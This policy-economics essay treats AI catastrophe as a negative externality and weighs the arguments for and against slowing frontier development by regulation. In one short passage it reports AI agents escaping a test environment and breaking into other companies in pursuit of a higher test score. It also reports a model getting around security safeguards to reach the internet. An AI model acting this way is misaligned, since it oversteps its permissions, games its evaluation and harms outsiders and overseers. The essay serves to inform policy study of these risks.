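# Market failure in the development of transformative AI, and why regulation struggles to correct it

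## What an externality is and how an AI catastrophe fits the definition

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that could change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The companies closest to building it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train today's most capable AI models and are called frontier developers. They keep much of the profit when a model succeeds, but if one of their models caused a catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on people who neither built it nor bought it. Economists call such harm a negative externality, and they have argued for a century that markets without intervention produce too much of whatever causes it.

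People who accept that description still disagree about what to do. Some want governments to intervene before competition pushes AI development ahead of safety work. Others expect that regulation to slow AI would do more harm than good, and a third group would let development continue but make developers pay for the danger it creates. The economics behind the dispute is fairly simple, and much of it predates computers.

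### Costs and benefits that no price covers

In an ordinary market, a firm makes a profit by producing something people value more than the labour and materials that went into it. The firm has to pay for those inputs, and customers can choose not to buy, so a profit is decent evidence that the firm has done some good. This reasoning holds only if everyone the firm affects has some transaction with it.

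In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Pigou worked out what happens when the condition fails. He compared the return that an extra pound of investment brings the investor with the return it brings society. Self-interested investors put their money where the private return is highest, which serves society only where the two returns coincide. The returns differ when someone serving a paying customer incidentally helps or harms somebody else, and there is no practical way to charge those who benefit or compensate those who are harmed. One of his examples was factory smoke, which costs a town extra laundry and lighting and damages its buildings and vegetables, though none of these costs appear in the factory's accounts.

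Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish externalities from harms to a product's own buyers by asking who can avoid the harm. A household that distrusts an AI system can decline to buy it, but it cannot avoid the effects of other people's use, such as a more polarised electorate.

A positive externality, by contrast, is a benefit to others that the producer cannot charge for. Pigou thought scientific research was the most important example. The textbook chapter *Public Goods* estimates that, for inventions in general, perhaps a third to a half of the social benefit spills over to others. AI developers produce both positive and negative externalities, so we can't tell from the presence of externalities alone whether the world is getting too much AI or too little.

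Some benefits spread so widely that hardly anyone can make money from them. Econlib's *Public Goods and Externalities* gives the example of a fireworks show. Neighbours can watch from their windows without a ticket, which makes the show non-excludable, and one more spectator takes nothing from the others, which makes it non-rivalrous. A good with both properties is a public good. Each neighbour does best by letting the others pay, which is called free-riding. If enough of them do this, the show doesn't happen, even though they would all have enjoyed it.

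Much AI safety research is a public good. If one developer pays for a test that reliably shows when a model is deceiving its operators, and publishes it, every rival can use the test and people everywhere are a little safer, including those in countries that spent nothing. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by Andrew Leigh, treats the risk of extinction as depending on two stocks, dangerous capability and defensive capacity. Leigh argues that firms have strong reasons to build up capability, because it brings profit or strategic advantage, but weaker reasons to build up defences, whose benefits spill over to rivals and later generations. Developers will still pay for some safety work unprompted, since a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. The shortfall is probably worst in work that protects outsiders and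 that customers never notice.

### A release with a 1% chance of disaster

An AI catastrophe could happen in several ways. In an accident, a system fails unintentionally, for instance while running a power grid. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a capable model to cause harm, for instance by designing a pathogen. In loss of control, a system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and people can no longer correct it or shut it down.

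All of these can impose the same kind of cost. In a hypothetical case, a developer worth $500 billion could release a new model early. Early release would earn the developer $20 billion and give users $30 billion in value beyond what they pay, but it would also carry a 1% chance of a disaster that costs outsiders $10 trillion. A loss on that scale is plausible. An article on AI liability in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone $16 trillion.

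| $ billion | No disaster (99%) | Disaster (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, with no liability | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| Users | +30 | +30 | +30 |
| Outsiders | 0 | −10,000 | −100 |
| Society as a whole | +50 | −9,950 | −50 |

The expected loss to outsiders is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. The release also brings gains of $50 billion, so in expectation it leaves society $50 billion worse off. If the developer bears no liability, it gains $20 billion and goes ahead. It can do this without malice and with full knowledge of the 1% risk. The release causes no harm 99 times in 100, so anyone who judges by results then sees only the $50 billion benefit.

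Liability would change the developer's calculation of costs and benefits, but only up to the amount the firm can pay. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who describes catastrophic risks as "massive negative externalities, often dwarfing the balance sheet of any individual firm."

### Pigou's fee and Coase's bargain

Pigou wanted the state to close the gap between private and social returns by taxing activities that harm outsiders and subsidizing those that help them. He cited the special taxes on alcohol and the British duties on petrol and motor cars, which paid for the roads that the cars wore out. A Pigouvian fee equals the expected harm to others, which is $100 billion in this example. A developer who would earn only $20 billion from release would therefore wait. The fee also gives the developer a reason to pay for more testing. If more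 tests reduced the chance of disaster to 0.1%, the fee would drop to $10 billion, and release would be profitable as long as the tests cost less than the remaining $10 billion.

A fee for expected harm can, on its own, block releases that would benefit society. At a risk of 0.3%, the expected harm is $30 billion and society would still gain $20 billion from the release, but the developer would hold back because the $30 billion fee exceeds its $20 billion profit. The release would also give users $30 billion in benefits that the developer cannot collect. (Economists class a paying customer's gain as consumer surplus, not as an externality, but the effect on the developer's choice is the same.) A bounty equal to that benefit would make the developer's gain match society's.

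Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected to how Pigou's followers framed the question. He argued that harm is reciprocal. Stopping a factory's smoke spares the neighbours but hurts the factory, so one has to ask which harm is worse. His main illustration is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy three tons of crops a year, and three steers destroy six. A ton sells for $1, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, keeping the third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 not to keep it, and keeping it means giving up that payment. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if the extra meat is worth more than $3 on top of his other costs. When bargaining is free, the parties reach the efficient herd size under either rule, and the law decides only who pays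 whom.

The same bargain is possible in theory for the AI release. Outsiders would pay up to $100 billion to have it postponed, while the developer and its users together would lose $50 billion, so a payment anywhere between those sums could leave everybody better off. But $100 billion divided among 8 billion people is $12.50 each. Nobody will study frontier models, track down the other parties and negotiate a contract for $12.50, and each person would rather the others paid. Coase wrote that real bargains cost money to find, strike and police. He named the smoke nuisance, which affects a vast number of people, as a case where those costs may be too high and government regulation may do better. He also warned that regulation is costly, that fallible officials make it under political pressure, and that doing nothing is sometimes the best option.

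Future people cannot bargain. As Leigh puts it in the Australian Treasury lecture, they have the biggest stake in survival and no way to vote, buy insurance or sue. Much earlier, Sidgwick observed in *The Principles of Political Economy* that competition does not necessarily provide enough for "utilities distant in time", and Pigou called government "the trustee for unborn generations". How much weight future people's losses receive depends on the discount rate. Leigh notes that at 5% a year, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five hundred years from now, a conclusion he expects most people to reject. Even giving future generations no weight, Jones (2025) finds in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers.

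### What sets this externality apart

An AI catastrophe could affect everyone, unlike chimney smoke that drifts a few miles and that a town can regulate itself. James Miller's essay *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* discusses pollution that affects the whole planet, for which private negotiation and domestic law are not enough and countries have only weak and complicated ways to make joint decisions.

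The disaster is also improbable in any one year. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose figures Leigh uses in the Australian Treasury lecture, gives roughly a 10% chance that AI whose aims diverge from human ones will cause an existential catastrophe over the coming century. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 1,000 a year. A manager or minister who ignores a danger of that size will almost certainly see no catastrophe while in office, so the decision will look sensible.

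There is also no historical record from which to price the risk of an AI catastrophe. Leigh notes that the annual chance of a house fire is about 1 in 300, which lets an insurer set a premium and a city decide how many firefighters to hire. With AI, even a run of releases without a disaster would be weak evidence that the risk is low. If each of fifty early releases had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, there would still be about a 60% chance that none did. Older dangerous technologies are poor guides too. Siegmann (2023) points out in *Economics and AI Risk* that AI has many more developers than nuclear or biological technology, most of them seeking profit, that models are much easier to copy, and that the threats are less well understood and could come from far more directions.

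Easy copying makes some mistakes hard to undo, since nobody can recall a model once copies have spread. In the worst cases the damage itself is permanent. Leigh writes social welfare as

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt,

where c_t is consumption at time t, u the wellbeing that it yields, ρ the discount rate, and S_t a term equal to 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards; E marks an expected value. A depression or a war pushes c down for some years. Extinction sets S to zero for good, and no later generation gets to learn from the error. The $10 trillion in the example is mild by comparison. Jones reckons that people would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death. If the 1% were a chance of everyone dying, a single city of a million people who valued their lives at that rate would account for the whole $100 billion.

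Experts also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who like Hinton have won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, call such fears overblown. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Leigh cites, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. This disagreement makes it hard to set a fee, because the release in the example would be a net loss to society of $50 billion at a 1% risk but a net gain of $40 billion at 0.1%.

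Siegmann suggests that forecasts might in time do for AI policy what estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more ton of emissions, have done for climate policy, though she expects AI to be harder to quantify and experts to remain more divided. Guerreiro and colleagues identify a deeper problem. In their model, developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and the regulator cannot observe developers' beliefs, so taxes based on expected or actual harm generally fail to produce the right amount of testing and release. For example, a developer who thinks a disaster is impossible will ignore a tax that is due only after one.

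### How much of the cost is external

*Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024), a guide for donors from the charity Founders Pledge, compares the costs of AI to those that chemical companies impose by polluting rivers. Matthew Barnett disagreed in a comment on the guide. The owner of a chemical works can live upstream, but an existential catastrophe would kill or ruin AI developers along with everyone else, so Barnett wrote that it is unclear whether rational and fully informed developers would have any incentive to race. He thought the main danger was a "knowledge problem", in that nobody can easily predict what the wide use of AI will do over long periods. That problem calls for investigation rather than the tax that would suit an externality.

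Barnett is right that the cost is only partly external. Suppose that the disaster in the example also wipes out the developer. A 1% chance of losing $500 billion is an expected loss of $5 billion, which cuts the developer's gain from early release to $15 billion. The firm now has a stake in safety, but it is a twentieth the size of the outsiders' stake, and the firm still releases. Its leaders would lose more than money. A reader of Miller's *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* asked whether a chief executive who valued survival, and who believed superintelligence to be near and bad, would really do best by steering more resources into capabilities. The answer depends a good deal on what the executive expects rivals to do.

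The knowledge problem is harder to separate from the externality than Barnett's comment implies. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) treats them together, as a failure of markets both to measure the risks of AI and to price its externalities. There is good reason to do so, because the developer spends the time and money to find out how dangerous a model is, while most of the people this protects are outsiders. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, unregulated developers therefore make the wrong choices about testing as well as about release.

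## The case that competition will outrun safety unless governments step in

One of the clearest arguments for intervention is *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, by James Miller, an economist who usually defends markets. Miller has a doctorate from the University of Chicago and wrote a free-market textbook. He credits markets with making most people in developed countries richer than medieval kings. He also thinks they are probably leading humanity towards an "uncontrollable artificial superintelligence that probably kills everyone". His argument for that conclusion starts with a much smaller problem.

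### From a noisy bakery to a disputed danger

Miller begins with Adam Smith's observation that people feel their own small injuries more keenly than a disaster that strikes strangers. His students admit that if they cut off a fingertip while watching news of an earthquake that had killed 100,000 people, they would tell their mothers about the finger. Markets work anyway, because a baker who wants customers has to make good bread whether or not he cares about them. Miller then supposes that the bakery is noisy and changes the nuisance step by step until it resembles AI.

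A bakery's noise bothers only the people nearby, who can deal with it privately. The bakery can compensate them, or those who mind most can move away and make room for people who mind less. Customers are unlikely to solve the problem by shopping elsewhere, because a bakery that spends nothing on soundproofing can charge less. Someone who would like a quieter town still buys the cheaper loaf, since one purchase makes no audible difference.

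If the bakery pollutes a whole city's air, private bargaining becomes impractical, as Coase recognised in the case of smoke, and few people will leave the city to escape one bakery. But the city's government can still act. Miller points to the clean air and water in almost all cities in wealthy countries, and adds that measuring air quality helps officials design rules and check whether they work.

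When pollution affects the whole planet, only an agreement between countries can control it, and Miller points to climate change as a sign of how hard such an agreement is to reach.

Miller next supposes that the pollution brings benefits now and does its damage later. A homeowner who plans to sell this year will still repair a roof that is due to fail in ten years, because buyers pay more for a sound roof. A politician who prevents a distant disaster has no similar way to benefit now. Voters have little reason to study the question, since each vote counts for so little. Miller gives the example of America's entitlement programmes, whose finances politicians keep putting off fixing although delay raises the eventual cost. Under these conditions, even a government with full authority over the polluter may not act.

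Finally, people disagree about whether the pollution is harmful and when its effects will appear, and political leaders do not understand how it works. Regulators can measure smog, but they would have no agreed way to measure this pollution. Miller thinks AI combines all of these features with the prospect of trillions of dollars in profit for whoever builds it.

The later steps fit AI less well than when Miller wrote. Some developers now expect serious dangers within months, which is within a politician's term of office, and the heads of the leading companies have publicly agreed that there is something to worry about. A danger that crosses borders is still difficult to address.

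### Why people might carry on regardless

Miller argues that a worker who believes AI will probably kill everyone can still justify staying in her job. If she leaves, her employer hires the next-best candidate, so her departure slows the work only by the difference between them. If her replacement is 95% as productive, quitting removes only 5% of her contribution but costs her the whole salary. A firm that slows down faces a similar problem, because its rivals may overtake it. Everyone involved could therefore see that they were pushing humanity towards extinction, be willing to give up a good deal of wealth to reduce the danger, and still keep going.

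The argument about workers is weaker if they are hard to replace or if they leave together. A few do leave, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He quit the industry in September 2026 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

Miller suggests that governments could let the existing AI firms collude to slow down, a remedy that economists normally condemn. Smith warned that people in the same trade seldom meet without conspiring to raise prices. Miller expects collusion to raise the firms' profits and reduce innovation, and he concedes that they might become too powerful or even use their position to take over the world. He thinks it could still be the lesser evil. One reader of the essay replied that each firm would have a large incentive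 to defect, since it could pull ahead while the others waited.

Even a cartel that held together would solve only part of the problem. Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, a law review article, traces the market failure to two causes. Developers are under pressure to outpace their competitors, and they bear only a fraction of the harm their systems may do. Collusion relieves the competitive pressure, but the rest of the harm would still fall on outsiders.

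The developer in the earlier example shows the difference. It stood to gain $20 billion from early release, and its own expected loss was $5 billion if a disaster would ruin it too. Suppose that much of the $20 billion came from beating rivals to market, and that early release would be worth only $4 billion under an agreement to wait. The developer would then wait out of self-interest alone. But if early release were still worth $6 billion, it would release early without considering the $100 billion expected loss to outsiders.

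### Kolt's account of the market failure

Kolt argues that competition affects a developer's choices at every stage. Holding back an impressive model damages the firm's reputation and revenue, and money spent on safety can't go to something more lucrative. A firm may even leave out an effective safeguard it has already built, because the safeguard makes the product slower or less useful. Cautious firms fall behind, and the firms most willing to take risks end up doing the most advanced work. Kolt accepts that competition also brings useful products to people sooner, and that leading developers employ safety teams, but finds that these teams have few resources compared with those devoted to capabilities. Medical researchers have to study the side effects of new treatments, whereas only about 2% of papers at the leading AI conference concerned safety, by one count that Kolt cites.

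Kolt gives the example of an AI tool that writes software with security flaws. The programmer who uses the tool gets worse code, but the people who later run the software suffer most, and they never chose the tool and have little recourse against the company that made it.

Victims have trouble recovering their losses for several reasons. They may be unable to prove that the toolmaker was at fault, since the programmer who failed to check the code may be liable instead. Each victim may also lose too little to make a claim worthwhile, even when the total is large. In the worst cases, the total may be more than the toolmaker or its insurer could ever pay, which makes the toolmaker what lawyers call judgment-proof.

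Pressure from customers doesn't solve the problem. Programmers often cannot tell how secure the generated code is, so they won't pay extra for a safer tool. The tool's developers may not know how to guarantee safe code even when a customer asks for it. Customers who realise this stop asking, and the developers lose another reason to invest in safety.

Kolt concludes that "the case for robust policy intervention is strong". Because the worst harms are hard to predict, Kolt wants regulators to use varied measures that are unlikely to fail together, to keep testing new ones, and to give worst-case outcomes more weight when they compare costs and benefits.

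### How much safety would be worth paying for

Jones suggests a way to estimate the unpriced cost. When American agencies set safety rules, they value preventing one death at about $10 million. By his calculation, avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger will arrive once in the next 10 to 20 years, this could justify spending 5–10% of income each year, before accounting for how well the spending works. For comparison, Jones cites the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

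His model takes it for granted that AI will be built and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. A typical person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years. At the end of that time, a single disaster kills everyone with probability

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where x is spending on safety, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and α measures how quickly money removes it. In the baseline case δ₀ is 1%, money can remove half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Future generations count for nothing.

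With these numbers, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Optimal spending falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5% and rises to 23.2% if it is 2%. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, optimal spending is 5.9%. It is zero if the initial risk is just 0.1%, or if the spending is a fifth as effective.

Since no one knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations that drew them from wide ranges, with the initial risk anywhere between zero and 2%. The best level of spending was at least 1% of GDP a year in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he raised the upper limit on the initial risk to 10%, the share of runs in which it was best to spend at least 1% rose to 86.5%.

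However, these recommendations look too high on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person at today's incomes. It would reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the risk, but only one year when calculating the cost. With the full cost included, the first dollar spent in the baseline case would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend would be zero. If the risk were 5%, the lower of the medians in the survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier, the first dollar would buy about two dollars' worth.

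By a simpler calculation, spending 1% of GDP would cost about $850 per person a year, or $8,500 over ten years, and would be worthwhile if it lowered everyone's risk of death by 0.085 percentage points. If the initial risk is 1%, the spending has to eliminate about a twelfth of it, which seems achievable. If the risk is 0.1%, it has to eliminate 85%, which seems much harder. The case for spending this much therefore depends mainly on the size of the risk and how far money can reduce it, neither of which anyone has measured.

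For the United States, 1% of GDP is roughly $290 billion a year. Jones thinks people are very likely underinvesting, although he gives no estimate of current spending. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. Even if each cost $5 million a year, the total would be about $500 million, or less than 0.2% of $290 billion. Salaries are not the whole cost, however. Jones counts lost economic activity as part of the cost of fighting Covid, and by the same reasoning the profit a developer gives up by waiting is also spending on safety.

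### A small cost to outsiders

In July 2026, some outsiders did suffer harm of this kind. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts that the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself days before OpenAI connected it with the test, and by then had already told law enforcement, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

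The breach hurt nobody and did very little economic damage. Still, Hugging Face's staff had to deal with the consequences of an experiment they had no part in and could not refuse. The incident also affected OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had forced the company to pause training its models.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the next such incident could be far worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warns that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults might take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his personal judgment and he does not derive it from a model, but a loss of that size would be big enough to bankrupt many companies.

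### What developers asked for in 2026

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,171 employees of frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Pacing means holding AI capabilities back so that safety work can keep up. Its opposite, racing, means developing AI at full speed because a rival may do so. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Miller had made much the same argument, but this time it came from people inside the firms.

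The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that pacing would require. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately, as Nolan points out, and they made no commitments of their own. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. A common limit would cost the signatories' employers less than slowing down alone, so the request fits their commercial interest as well as their stated fears.

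Amodei went further in his September essay. He had thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because of the OpenAI breach and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. He now believes an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

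He proposed three steps. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic only to admitting the evaluators. He noted that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, which is close to Miller's idea of permitting collusion. He was unwilling to slow down by more than American companies' lead over Chinese ones.

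*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how his main rivals agreed within hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns a competing AI developer, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed on the need to pace, and said in an interview that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. In these replies, none of the three committed to slowing down by any particular amount.

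They had reasons besides safety to agree. Members of Congress were demanding action on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems, so Berkowitz suggests that endorsing restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by companies to shape rules in their own favour.

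### How far one company has slowed down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) asked for a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits on recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development more generally. In the meantime, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve, and promised not to use any new frontier model for research on improving later ones during the first 14 days after training.

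Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" among American companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. The promised 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommends. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the need to keep up with rivals. Amodei describes the waiting period as an experiment that may grow longer, so competition may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic had sold shares to the public only weeks earlier, and their price rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement. One morning's price is thin evidence, but the rise doesn't suggest that investors expected the delay to be ruinous.

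Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day proposing shared safety standards and limits, to be revised over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

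Critics thought Anthropic had offered far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and likens Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Even if rapid self-improvement took six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, which he considers an optimistic assumption, a 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days.

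Amodei believes that competition can improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". So scarce, talented workers do have some influence over their employers, contrary to the simplest version of Miller's argument. But they can reward only the practices they know about, and Amodei admits that a leading company also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, regards Anthropic's standards as "woefully inadequate" and so thinks the safety gains do not justify the faster progress.

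Anthropic's delays count against the claim that no company can slow down alone. They also suggest that a company acting alone will delay much less than its chief executive, in this case Dario Amodei, thinks wise. Anthropic would lose much less by waiting if a law made every American developer wait too, so it has a commercial reason to want such a law whether or not the danger is as great as Amodei says. Its support for the law is therefore weaker evidence of its concern than the revenue and time it gives up before one exists.

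## The case against slowing AI development by rule

A law that made every American developer wait would also delay any benefits of their models, and opponents think this loss would be large. They also argue that slower progress may not be safer, that a rival country would take the lead, and that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Some doubt that a catastrophe is likely enough to affect policy.

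### Benefits that a fee on harm leaves out

Some of AI's value goes to people who never pay the developer. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Any mathematician can build on a published proof for free. The benefits in medicine could be far larger. Jones (2023) notes in *The A.I. Dilemma* that researchers already use AI to study protein folding and discover drugs. He suggests that an AI that could raise economic growth to 10% a year might also find cures for cancer and heart disease.

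A fee based only on harm ignores these benefits. That is why the developer in the earlier example, with $20 billion to gain from early release, would hold back at a 0.3% risk even though society would benefit:

| Chance of disaster | Expected harm, and so the fee ($ billion) | Society's gain from release ($ billion) | Developer's profit after the fee ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | −50 | −80 |
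| 0.3% | 30 | +20 | −10 |
| 0.1% | 10 | +40 | +10 |

The fee blocks a beneficial release whenever the risk is between 0.2% and 0.5%. That range widens if people who aren't customers also benefit. If the model's discoveries were worth another $40 billion to researchers elsewhere, release would benefit society at any risk below 0.9%, but the fee would still block it above 0.2%. A fixed waiting period is even cruder, because it delays safe and dangerous models alike.

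This is a good argument for adding a bounty to the fee, although officials would then have to estimate the benefits as well as the harm. It doesn't justify charging nothing, because a delay only postpones most benefits, whereas extinction is permanent. The main exception is the benefit lost to people who die while waiting for a cure.

### Doubts about the danger itself

Someone who puts the chance of disaster far below 0.2% can accept this arithmetic and still see little need to slow down. Besides LeCun and Sutton, the doubters include the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who has criticised AI "alarmism". However, International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he also favoured safe development and more cooperation with China.

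Sceptics can point out that nobody has measured the risk. Jones describes the annual extinction risks of 1% and 2% in one of his models as "completely made up"; he chose them to show how the trade-off works. If the imagined loss is large enough, even a tiny invented probability can seem to justify almost any restriction, although the losses from the restriction are real and begin immediately.

But very low estimates have no better track record. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. His figure is also a personal judgement. When informed people disagree this widely, anyone who wants to set the danger aside needs a reason to be confident that it is tiny, and a lack of data is not such a reason.

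### Whether faster progress lowers the total risk

Slowing down could even make a catastrophe more likely. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) observe that the world is already dangerous, so standing still is not safe. They distinguish two kinds of risk. State risk comes from being at a certain level of technology, such as the continuing danger of war in a world with nuclear weapons. Transition risk comes from moving to a new level, such as the danger that an experiment with an untried technology goes wrong.

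The chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe is

S = e^(−∫δ_t dt),

where δ_t is the hazard, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain sooner or later. If it depends only on the level of technology, A, one can add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

∫δ_t dt = ∫δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

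The speed of progress, dA/dt, appears only in the denominator. If a stage of technology carries a hazard of 0.1% a year, passing through it in five years instead of ten cuts the risk it adds from about 1% to 0.5%. The next stage may be more dangerous, but civilisation would have reached it anyway. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the following century again.

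Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model adds a reason for the hazard to fall. In it, a planner can give up consumption for safety. While society is poor, the planner accepts danger in return for growth. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and the future becomes more valuable, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard first rises and then falls, which they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern proposed for pollution.

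The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that safety spending works well enough that society could reduce the hazard by holding consumption constant and devoting all further growth to safety. The second is that the value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer. Economists measure how quickly it falls with a parameter, γ, and in the model humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5.

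In their illustration, today's hazard is 0.1% a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points, while a one-year standstill would lower it by less than 0.1 points. A one-year delay would therefore improve the chance of survival overall if it reduced the risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points.

The argument is weaker for transition risk, which seems closer to what people fear from a first superintelligent system. Suppose doubling the speed of development multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ. The dangerous period lasts half as long, so the total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk. If ζ is 2, perhaps because hurried developers skip tests, doubling the speed doubles the total risk.

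A good policy response can make speed less dangerous, because faster experimentation gives the planner a reason to spend more on safety. This works best when one measure covers many experiments. For example, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens covers every laboratory, whereas safety equipment has to be installed in each one. In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

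The result also requires all technologies to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of survival falls to zero. An AI race resembles this counterexample if safety research takes time that more money and computing power can't replace.

Governments may not behave like the planner either. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, Carl Shulman objected that fear of conquest can lead countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. They also say they are not arguing against regulating the use of risky technology, since growth in their model reduces risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

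James Pethokoukis goes further in *AI acceleration* (Faster, please!). He thinks rich, inventive societies can deal with problems as they arise, and concludes that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." Wealth does help with problems that people survive, but the paper he relies on gives little support for speeding up AI alone.

### How much risk the benefits would justify

Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for AI's potential benefits, leaving aside the dangers of stagnation. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% extinction risk for each year of use. A year of life in the United States is now worth about six times a person's annual consumption, and that ratio rises with income. In the model, the best time to stop using the AI is when the ratio reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

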